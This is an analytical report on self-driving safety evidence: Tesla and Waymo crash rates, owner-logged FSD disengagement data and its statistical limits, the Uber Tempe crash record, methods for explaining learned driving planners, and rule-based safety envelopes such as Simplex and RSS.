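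The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which gives roughly 12 crashes per million miles. This rate isn't comparable to Waymo's 0.67, which counts only crashes with an injury. In the earlier reports that IIHS examined, only 22% of the crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police.

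Motorhead describes one crash of a driverless Tesla that put someone in hospital. If that was the only crash with an injury, Tesla's rate is about 0.5 per million miles, but with one event the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 3. Waymo's rate in Austin is 0.52, and the human benchmark there is 3.25. Tesla has far too little injury data to be ranked against Waymo, and the data don't support Motorhead's headline that the robotaxis are less safe than people.

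Some of these crashes are also poor evidence about the driving network. According to Motorhead, a remote operator was driving in five of the 43, usually because the car had stopped or couldn't continue alone. The operator caused the collision in these cases, but was needed because the network had failed to proceed. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

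*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a newer count of eight crashes in two months for Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven, which is not available.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Motorhead reports Tesla's claim that customers using FSD under supervision have about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Tesla thinks the best comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and those under manual control, because the same equipment records both.

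Tesla also estimates a national average by comparing the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing with the total distance that Americans drive. The national data have no suitable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla applies the proportions from its manually driven cars. It estimates minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major ones in its own fleet, so the national figure for minor collisions partly reflects Tesla's own cars. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could skew the average in either direction, but calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable".

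Supervision creates a bigger problem. When the software fails but the driver brakes in time, the mile still counts as safe, so the figures measure the software and the driver together. Owners' logs of takeovers provide some separate evidence about the software.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD. Suppose that people and FSD both have one crash per million miles on easy roads and five on difficult ones. If 90% of FSD miles are on easy roads, its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. If 60% of manual miles are on easy roads, the manual rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. FSD appears to cut crashes by 46%, although it is no safer than people on either kind of road. Separating highways from other roads removes part of this effect, but drivers may still switch FSD off at an awkward junction or in heavy rain.

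The same effect could raise Tesla's average crash rate even if its software drove just as well as before on each type of road. City streets are harder, and in Tesla's safety reports, the share of FSD miles off the highway rose from 36% to 42% within a year. This complicates Motorhead's argument that Tesla's crashes are growing faster than its miles. Motorhead reports that airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance engaged rose by 186% off the highway and 160% on it in the first nine months of 2026.

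### Why crash records can't isolate architecture

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis | Customers' Teslas with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and maps | Cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps | Mainly cameras | Mainly cameras |
| Roads | Mapped urban areas | A limited robotaxi area | Highways and city streets nationwide |
| Human role | No driver in the car | No driver in the car, but remote operators sometimes drive | The driver supervises throughout |
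| Crashes counted | Injury and airbag crashes | All reportable crashes | Major and minor collisions in Tesla's own data |
| Comparison group | Local human drivers, adjusted by area | None | Manually driven Teslas and a national estimate |
| Distance | 271.3 million driverless miles | Nearly 2 million driverless miles | Billions of supervised miles |

Crash totals for Tesla and Waymo can't isolate the effect of architecture, because only two companies are being compared and they differ in several ways. Suppose better data eventually showed that Tesla's robotaxis had three times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's on similar roads. The architecture might account for all of that difference. But the ratio would be the same if Waymo's extra sensors and maps cut its crashes to a sixth while its architecture doubled them.

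Both companies now use driving errors to train perception, so comparing them also wouldn't show how a modular pipeline performs against an end-to-end system. Waymo's software changed during the period its record covers, so even that record reflects more than one design.

### A comparison that could

To isolate the effect of architecture, one company would have to test different driving software in cars with identical sensors, maps and safety envelopes. It could train three versions on the same recordings with the same amount of computation: separately trained learned modules, a structured end-to-end system and a monolithic network. It would also have to record how often the safety envelope intervened, because a good envelope could hide a bad planner's mistakes. A fourth version with hand-written planning rules and the same perception modules as the first would show how much of any difference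 came from learning to plan.

Closed-loop simulation could rule out a clearly worse version, provided that every version worked from sensor data and the simulated traffic didn't follow the same rules as one of the versions. On the road, the company would randomly assign versions to cars each day, and the cars would drive the same streets at the same hours. An outside body would classify the crashes, and neither it nor the safety drivers would know which version a car was running.

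Such a trial would be long. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

millions of miles = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two crash rates per million miles. If one version matched Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes and another halved that rate, each would need about 70 million miles. To detect a 20% reduction, each would need about 530 million, nearly twice Waymo's total to date. Near misses are more frequent and would require fewer miles, but the company would first have to show that a version with fewer near misses also has fewer crashes.

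## What do Tesla owners' logs show about the switch?

Many Tesla owners drove both v11, which had a largely hand-written planner, and v12, which replaced it with a neural network on city streets. A few hundred have logged how often they had to take control. These rough records show no clear improvement from v11 to v12 but large gains in v13 and v14.

### How the tracker works

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the first customers to test FSD, runs the FSD Community Tracker, a public website that pools these logs. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that volunteer drivers record problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later. The site names its top contributors each week, which makes logging a friendly competition.

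The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement when the driver has to steer, brake or press the accelerator firmly to correct the car. A disengagement is critical if safety was at stake, such as when the car was about to run a red light or was on the wrong side of the road. Taking over because of a wrong lane, a clumsy merge or courtesy to another driver is non-critical. A light tap on the accelerator or a touch of the turn signal doesn't count as a disengagement.

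The driver decides which category applies. If the car passes close to a parked van, one owner may brake and log a critical disengagement, another may brake and call it non-critical, and a third may let the car carry on and log nothing.

The site also gives separate figures for city driving, which are lower because city streets are harder. People often confuse the two sets. In January 2025 Musk shared a chart from the tracker with the comment "This is what exponential improvement looks like". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing*, reports v13's figures as 724 highway miles and 40 city miles per critical intervention. But the chart almost certainly counted disengagements of every kind, because a car that needed a critical intervention every 40 miles in the city could not have averaged hundreds of miles between them on all roads, as v13 did at the time.

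### Miles per critical disengagement, from v11 to v14

Around August 2024, Electrek reported that v12.3.6 was averaging 181 miles between critical disengagements on all roads. By February 2025, the v12.5 builds averaged 183 miles and v13 averaged 489, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*. Later that year, Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* reported averages of 342 miles for v13.2.9 and more than 500 for the other v13.2 builds.

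Dominik Roth downloaded the data behind the site's charts, including records from 387 contributors, for the June 2026 blog analysis *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. The table shows those figures next to the earlier ones.

| Version | All roads, reported at the time | All roads, Roth | City only, Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| v11.4.4 | – | 208 | – |
| v12.3 | 181 (v12.3.6) | 177 | 121 |
| v12.5 | 183 | 273 | 129 |
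| v13.2 | 489, then 342 (v13.2.9) | 444 | 217 |
| v14.1 | – | 9,263 | 4,109 |
| v14.2 | – | 1,642 | 696 |
| v14.3 | – | 1,750 | 853 |

The two sources disagree about v12.5, perhaps because they averaged its builds differently. The city figure for v14.2 has also changed, with Benzinga reporting 809 miles in March 2026. Even so, the overall rise is too large to dismiss. Between v12.3 and v14.3, the distance per critical disengagement grew about tenfold on all roads and sevenfold in cities.

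### How much could be luck?

Smaller changes are harder to interpret, because critical disengagements are rare and the tracker covers few miles. The figure of 181 for v12.3.6 came from about 24,000 miles, so owners had logged about 133 critical disengagements. If they had driven another 24,000 miles with the same software, they would have logged a slightly different number by chance. For independent events, the standard calculation (based on the Poisson distribution) gives a 95% range of about 111 to 158 for the underlying number. Dividing the distance by each gives the range for the average:

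24,000 / 158 ≈ 152 miles and 24,000 / 111 ≈ 216 miles

When Electrek reported 331 miles between critical disengagements for the new v12.5, owners had driven only 1,591 miles with it, which means about five critical disengagements. The 95% range for a count of five is 1.6 to 11.7, so the average could be from about 136 to 980 miles. That includes the whole range for v12.3.6. If v12.5 had been no better than its predecessor, the expected number of critical disengagements over that distance would have been 8.8, with about a 13% chance of five or fewer. The rise from 181 to 331 miles may therefore have been chance.

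The real uncertainty is larger because the events aren't independent. An owner whose commute includes a junction that the car always gets wrong may log the same failure every morning. The figure of 342 miles per event for v13.2.9 came from about 117 events in 40,000 miles of driving. A few owners with difficult commutes could have produced the drop from more than 500 miles without any change in the software, even though the drop is unlikely to be chance by the simple calculation.

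### The spike in v14

The tracker's average jumped to about 20 times v13's in October 2025, then fell by more than 80% with v14.2. Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research, cited the city figures as evidence that Tesla's safety had collapsed, according to Benzinga. Roth tested whether an influx of new users, worse software, or too little data on v14.1 explained the fall.

The first explanation, new users, seems plausible because Tesla gave v14.1 only to early-access users, whereas v14.2 came with a free 30-day trial for about 1.5 million cars. Roth removed everyone who had logged fewer than 50 miles. This changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point for every version, and Roth concluded that new users made no difference.

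However, half a point matters a great deal when the events are this rare:

| Share of drives with a critical disengagement | v14.1 | v14.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors with at least 50 miles | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| All contributors | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The share rises more than fivefold from v14.1 to v14.2 with the filter on, but less than doubles with everyone included. So new users don't seem to have made v14.2's results worse, but leaving out low-mileage contributors made v14.1 look much better. The filter is also a weak test of experience, since a new user can drive 50 miles in a day or two.

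To test whether the software had got worse, Roth compared 17 people who had usable records for both v13 and v14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement was on average 1.6 percentage points higher with v14, and 12 of the 17 improved. This is some evidence that v14 was better than v13, but it can't show whether v14.2 was worse than v14.1, because Roth grouped all v14 releases together.

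It also leaves out many contributors. The database has a zero for 76% of v14 records. Roth takes this to mean that those people never had a critical disengagement, but also reports that the database stores a perfect record as 1, so the zeros may be missing data.

Roth favors the explanation that v14.1's average came from too few miles and was bound to fall, but chance alone is an unlikely cause. If v14.1 was really no better than v14.2, it should have had about one critical disengagement every 1,642 miles. Even if the 9,263-mile average came from a single disengagement in 9,263 miles, the probability of one or fewer over that distance would be only about 2%.

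There must also have been more than one critical disengagement. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported an average of 732 miles per critical disengagement over roughly the first 4,000 miles of v14, which means five or six disengagements. To raise the average to 9,263 with those still in the data, owners would have had to drive more than 40,000 further miles without another. More likely, the filter removed some of the early disengagements, or the contributors changed.

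Roth cites a wide confidence interval for v14.1 as further support, but the interval in the published code runs only from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. Owners would have to log about 21,000 critical disengagements to estimate the average that precisely, so the interval must measure something else.

The v14.1 figure is therefore unreliable, and the logs can't show whether v14.2 made the driving worse. The later versions' averages are better evidence of what v14 achieved. They are about four times v13's, both in cities and on all roads, which is less than Roth's estimate of five to eight times.

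### Different drivers, roads and cars

A change in where contributors live can look like a change in the software. Roth found an average of 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. If half of the logged miles came from Texas and half from California, the combined average would be

1 / (0.5/2,524 + 0.5/345) ≈ 607 miles

If Texans then logged 90% of the miles, the average would rise to about 1,550 with no change in the software. The differences between states may also reflect just a few drivers, which is another reason to distrust small changes in the overall average.

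Comparing the same people on two versions removes part of this problem. Roth found 23 people with usable records for both v12 and v13. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 3.7 percentage points on average with v13, but the median change was zero and only 11 of the 23 improved. The share without any disengagement rose by 16.5 points. Most of these drivers probably had a smoother ride with v13, but the evidence that it was safer comes from a minority of them.

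Even the same owner may have driven different cars over time. v13 ran only on Tesla's newer computer, so any owner who moved to it from an older car changed hardware and software together. Owners may also have changed their routes, or tried harder roads as they came to trust the system.

Trust also affects when people take over, because a nervous driver brakes as soon as the car hesitates, while a confident one waits to see what it does. According to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*, the new counter displays how many miles the car has driven since the last human intervention. An owner with a streak of 200 miles may let the car stay in the wrong lane rather than take over and lose the streak.

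This makes one of Roth's findings harder to interpret. The share of drives without any disengagement fell from 83.1% in v14.2 to 64.5% in v14.3, while the share without a critical disengagement barely changed. Roth blames a fault in v14.3.2 and points to owners' complaints of needless braking and navigation errors. The share recovered in v14.3.3, but that version also introduced the counter. Either better software or drivers' greater reluctance to disengage would have raised the share.

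Averages over a whole version can also hide changes within it. Much of the "exponential improvement" that Musk praised came from comparing v13 with v12.5's highway average, which mixes builds from before and after the switch to a network. Owners had also logged only about 8,000 miles on v13 in total, so its highway figure rested on very little driving. Electrek noted that when the total had almost doubled, the highway average fell from 723 to 624 miles.

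### Tesla's promises and the logs

Tesla has its own data on interventions but has published only multiples. In autumn 2024 it issued monthly updates that promised, for example, a fourfold improvement without giving the starting figure, and Electrek reports that they stopped after two months. Owners' logs are the only public check on most of these claims:

- **v12.4:** Musk promised five to ten times as many miles per intervention. Tesla never released this version widely, so owners logged very little driving with it.
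- **v12.5:** Musk spoke of doubling the distance. The first 1,591 miles seemed to bear this out, but the later average of 183 miles was almost the same as v12.3.6's. Roth's higher figure of 273 would be a rise of about half.
- **v13:** Tesla promised five to six times as many miles between necessary interventions as v12.5. The early logs showed 2.7 times as many, and Roth's figures give 1.6.

Electrek argues that the tracker's figures must be close to Tesla's own, since Musk shared them approvingly. But he shared them when they were flattering, so his approval is weak evidence.

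Tesla also gives no starting figure for its claim that v15 improves critical interventions 25-fold and, as Nedelea points out, doesn't describe the driving conditions. If v14 averaged 2,000 miles between critical interventions, v15 would average 50,000, close to the Electrek estimate that Faisal quotes. If Tesla started from v14.3's city average of 853 miles, v15 would average about 21,000. Tesla may also define "critical" differently from the tracker, or may have measured the improvement on selected difficult situations.

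Owners will need to drive a lot to test the claim. If they log no critical disengagements in M miles, they can be 95% confident only that the true average is above about M/3 miles per critical disengagement. Driving 10,000 miles without one would therefore show only that the average is above about 3,300 miles. Showing that it is above 50,000 would take about 150,000 miles without one, as much driving as the entire tracker held in August 2024.

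Even 50,000 miles would fall far short of Tesla's own target. Elluswamy has said that unsupervised driving requires as many miles per critical intervention as people drive per collision, a figure Electrek puts at 700,000. The standard is strict because many critical takeovers would not have ended in a collision.

Roth calculates that there are about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash with FSD. But drivers were supervising, so we can't tell from this ratio how many crashes they prevented. Similarly, Tesla reported no collisions caused by FSD in more than 793,000 miles of supervised European testing, but not how often the test drivers had to step in.

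Roth also projects that around 2031 FSD will reach about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement, roughly the level at which Waymo reportedly removed its safety drivers. The projection uses six data points, and some of the dates are wrong. It places v12.6.4 in mid-2023, before Tesla had given customers any version of v12, and v13.2.9 in mid-2024, before they had any version of v13.

### Was v12 better than v11?

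On all roads, v11.4.4 averaged 208 miles per critical disengagement and v12.3.6 averaged 181. The v11 figure falls within the 95% range for v12.3.6, so the logs show no clear difference between them. A later build, v12.6.4, averaged 209.

This comparison may miss a modest improvement in city driving, because v12.3.6 still used the old rules on highways, but it would probably show a large one. If v11 averaged 120 miles per critical disengagement in cities and 700 on highways, and owners drove equally far on each, the combined average would be about 205. Doubling only the city figure would have raised that average to about 357, well outside the range for v12.3.6. So if the contributors and their routes were similar, v12.3.6 was not twice as good as v11 in cities.

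In Roth's monthly data, the apparent improvement with v12 depends on which months are compared. The share of logged drives with a critical disengagement fell from 17.8% in November 2023, shortly before the first customers received v12, to 4.1% in February 2024. Much of that drop was a recovery from a bad autumn, since the share had been only 4.8% in March 2023, long before v12. Over the rest of 2024, it ranged from 3.3% to 8.9%.

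The comparison on highways is slightly more favourable to the network. Hetzner reports that the improvement to v13 looks much more gradual if one counts only the v12.5 builds released after Tesla replaced the highway rules. This suggests that those later builds were already better than the earlier ones, as one would expect if the network drove better than the rules. However, Hetzner gives no separate figures for the later builds, and the measure includes takeovers for comfort.

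The biggest gains came in v13 and v14, when Tesla kept the end-to-end design but changed the training, the size of the network and the computer in the car. Tesla never gave customers a v11-style planner with v14's data and hardware, so the logs can't show whether hand-written rules would have improved more slowly with the same resources, as a supporter of end-to-end learning might argue.

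## Can anyone tell why a learned driver acted as it did?

Owners' logs show how often a Tesla needed correcting, but not why. A crash investigator wants to know why in order to explain one decision, an engineer to find the faulty part, and a safety team to predict what the car will do in new situations. A method that works for one of these purposes can be useless for another. If a car brakes for a cyclist, a picture highlighting the cyclist may explain that decision, but it doesn't show whether the car would brake for a cyclist in heavy rain.

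### What investigators could trace in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, and it recorded what they produced. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used this record to reconstruct the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

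| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
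| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was doing 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away when its radar first detected her. Ordinary braking, at about 2 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

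By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 27 metres to stop at its hardest permitted braking and had only about 22. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The design also ruled out hard braking when it could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was still doing 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, just before impact.

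Investigators could use the record to explain the decision and identify several faults, but the system was unsafe even though its decisions could be traced. Engineers could have predicted this kind of failure from the design alone, and test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors.

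Even a record like this shows only when the label switched from "vehicle" to "other", not what in the lidar data caused the switch.

### Decoded objects and maps

A structured end-to-end system can produce a similar record, but as with Waymo's model, a correct object list doesn't prove that the planner used it. A better test is to delete an object from the planner's input and see whether the plan changes.

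Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, a planner that represents each detected object as a query. They removed one query at a time, without retraining, and measured

reliance on an object = distance between the plans with and without it

They compared the result with a separate score for how plausibly the object could affect the car, based on the object's position, speed and type. A planner that relies heavily on an object with a low score may have causal confusion. On nuScenes, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as far as irrelevant ones on average, but in some frames an irrelevant one moved it as far as a relevant one.

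The plausibility score is the weak point. A parked van beside the lane would probably score low because it isn't moving or in the way. The method could then flag a sensible reaction to the van's half-open door as a mistake. It also can't be used on objects the network never detected.

Researchers can also cut a whole connection to see whether the driving changes. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) describes a system that passes the objects selected by its reasoning to the planner, and reports that disabling this link can make the driving less safe. This is good evidence that the planner uses those objects. The same test doesn't work for outputs that a car doesn't need to drive, like those Tesla's network produces on request. Deleting such an output doesn't change the driving, so engineers would have to alter the signals inside the network instead.

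### Attention displays

Engineers can also draw a heat map over the camera image to highlight the regions that seem to have influenced the plan. Some maps show attention weights. The UniAD paper uses such maps to argue that the system's planner had picked up a car the tracker missed. An attention weight shows where one layer gathered information, but later layers may not use that information.

*TuringPAI* (2026) uses another method, Integrated Gradients. The software starts from a baseline image, gradually turns it into the real one, and measures how sensitive the planned trajectory is to each pixel along the way:

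pixel's score = (pixel − baseline pixel) × average sensitivity

A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a tyre in the road would score zero, even if the car swerved around it.

*TuringPAI* compares maps for two versions of a driving model by eye. In one scene, one version's map highlights the area around a pedestrian or cyclist more strongly than the other's, which may mean that this version used an extra cue. To test this, researchers could cover that part of the image, let the model plan again, and see whether the plan changes more than when they cover an equally large area elsewhere.

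*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) investigates whether such maps can help predict trajectory errors and collisions. These predictions could help a safety team even if the maps don't explain individual decisions, just as a fever can show that someone is ill without identifying the illness.

### Probing a network's predictions

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal signals. In their June 2026 study, Jeon and colleagues probed three planners that received object positions and maps instead of images. The first was a behaviour clone with 1.4 million parameters, the second had learned by reinforcement learning and had 1.2 million parameters, and the third was SMART, an existing model that forecasts the paths of several vehicles at once.

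The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each about 12.5 metres wide. They trained probes to predict which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Other probes predicted where the car itself would be, which served as a stand-in for its plan. A probe might learn to forecast on its own, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw inputs for comparison.

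The clone's signals contained far more information about its own future than about other vehicles. Probes for its own position scored above 50% on F1, an accuracy measure where 100% is perfect. Probes for other vehicles scored below 10%, though still higher than the probes on raw inputs. The clone's late recognition of dangerous vehicles, described earlier, occurred only in the last second before a collision.

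Jeon and colleagues also removed all the other vehicles from some scenes. The cars then left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should have been easier. The planners had apparently come to depend on traffic, a weakness that ordinary test scores would not reveal.

A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the planner uses it. To test that, the researchers changed the signals themselves. If w is the direction that a probe associates with a certain square, and g is the network's signal for one vehicle, they replaced g with

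g + α × w

where α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then ran as if that vehicle were heading for that square. In some cases they created a new situation, such as a vehicle moving into the car's path, and in others they corrected a mistaken prediction.

| Planner | Plan adapted to the new situation | Plan improved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
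| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The clone changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for speeding up. Correcting a wrong prediction improved the plan in 20 of 34 cases across the three planners. So prediction errors cause some bad plans, but a planner can also fail when the prediction is correct, and some plans were sound despite a wrong prediction.

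These results have limits. The "plan" was the output of a probe, so the study doesn't show that a car would have avoided a crash. Each square is wider than three traffic lanes, there were only 34 corrections, and the clone and the reinforcement-learning planner never trained on scenes with traffic lights. Both models are also thousands of times smaller than Alpamayo. A poor probe score doesn't prove that the network lacks the information, because the network may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

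### Do stated reasons match the driving?

Models such as Alpamayo write a reason before they generate a trajectory, which could help an investigator if it reflects how the model chose its action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that does this from reasoning that improves the driving. In 200 examples from the Alpamayo family, they found that reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the stated reason stayed the same or got worse.

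According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some designs produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, and the trajectory doesn't explicitly depend on the text. The two can then agree even if the text has no influence on the trajectory. To find out whether it has any, researchers have to change the text and see whether the trajectory changes too.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text a driving model produces influences its driving, using the CARLA simulator. One model, ORION, produced text that agreed with its changes of speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. While the car was on an empty road, the researchers inserted a passage that had accompanied braking, and ORION planned to cover less distance. The meaning of the passage did not matter, since the same words in random order had the same effect and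 the word "depicts" repeated had nearly twice the effect.

The meaning of the stated reason did affect how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. On an empty road, a false reason about a car ahead left it 20 metres short of its usual position after about six seconds. When the researchers inserted text about a clear road while a pedestrian stood near the kerb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the centre, it did so in three of four. It always stopped without the false text, and it stopped for a car blocking the lane regardless of the text. If stated reasons influence the driving, a mistaken one can therefore cause a crash. The effect may be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo was trained on real video, which differs from CARLA's simulated images.

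Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving and found a weaker link between text and trajectory. After they allowed for the effect of rewording that kept the meaning, changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its trajectory at most 19% as far as blanking out its cameras did. In unedited outputs, when the model wrote that it would move left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on a different dataset. Yet its trajectory changed more when they deleted the text than when they altered its meaning, so agreement between text and trajectory was again a poor guide to what caused the driving.

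The coin-toss result may exaggerate the mismatch, because a bend in the road can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts*. On a road that bends to the right, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it started. They judged 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand, in simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives. A third of the reasons were unreliable, usually because they mentioned something that the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't follow them.

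Yu and colleagues chose the scenes to cover many kinds of situation, so these rates don't describe everyday driving. Still, 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74, so a mismatch can serve as a warning. A match is only weak evidence that the text explains the decision, which matters if a company offers such text as evidence when it seeks approval.

### Editing a rule or retraining a network

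After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. None of those three changes would by itself make the software label her correctly, so the perception software had probably improved too.

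Rules can also conflict. The braking delay was meant to prevent needless emergency stops, so removing it could have caused more of them. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. Uber also reactivated Volvo's own emergency braking, which it had switched off during automated driving. Its engineers then had to decide which system should take priority when both sent braking commands.

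To correct a network, engineers add examples of the right behaviour and retrain it, because there is no single line of code to edit. Retraining can also change behaviour that was already good. In the two-weight example of the van door, raising u made the car more sensitive to the dark line along the door, but it would also make the car more sensitive to a similar-looking shadow.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu and Rao, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of such losses. It compared driving models with general-purpose models built on the same language models, and the driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect in traffic. Training for driving can apparently weaken abilities a model already had, and the wide range suggests that the method of training matters a great deal. The comparison doesn't show how often fixing one manoeuvre makes another worse.

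Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old examples with the new ones, limiting how far the retrained network departs from the original, and rerunning past tests. Guo and colleagues avoid retraining by hiding suspect objects from the planner while it runs. But this repair depends on the same plausibility score that might lead the system to dismiss the parked van.

Modular systems have the same problem when their modules are large networks, and at Waymo even the separate layer that checks trajectories uses AI. Readable outputs can help engineers identify which model failed, but they still have to probe that model, alter its inputs or retrain it to find out why, as they would with an end-to-end network.

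## Can fixed rules keep a learned planner safe?

Engineers can limit what a learned planner does without fully understanding how it works. In a typical safety envelope, a simpler program checks each trajectory the planner proposes, and a fallback takes over if the trajectory fails. If the planner proposes passing a cyclist with only 20 centimetres to spare, the program rejects the trajectory and the fallback slows the car down behind the cyclist. Engineers can prove useful facts about such a system, but the proofs depend on what the car detects and on the engineers' assumptions about other road users.

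### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its designers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for upgrading controllers while they were running. Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

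Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses list sorting to show how a simple, proven program can back up a complex one. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove that their implementation is correct. A faster program may be too complex to prove correct. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, and then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the final list is always correct.

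A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to accept the complex controller's command as long as the simple controller could still keep the system stable afterwards, and to reject it otherwise. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. It has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's, and the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

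*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a learned planner backed by a fallback controller to a learner in a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor can let the learner drive clumsily but has to take over while there is still time to stop. The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can be much less capable than the planner. For example, a fallback that can only stop the car doesn't need to be able to overtake a cyclist.

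### How far behind is far enough?

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gives such a checker precise limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

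They turned the rule about the car in front into a formula by imagining the worst reasonable case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car may be speeding up at that moment, continues to do so until it reacts, and then brakes only gently. The safe distance is

v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the gentlest braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking of the front car. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

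Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car.

1. At its original speed, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it reacts.
2. Its acceleration adds ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.4 metres and raises its speed to 21.5 metres per second.
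3. It then needs 21.5² / (2 × 4) = 57.8 metres to stop.
4. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest then.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

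| Change to one assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to react | 63 m |
| The rear car doesn't accelerate before reacting | 35 m |
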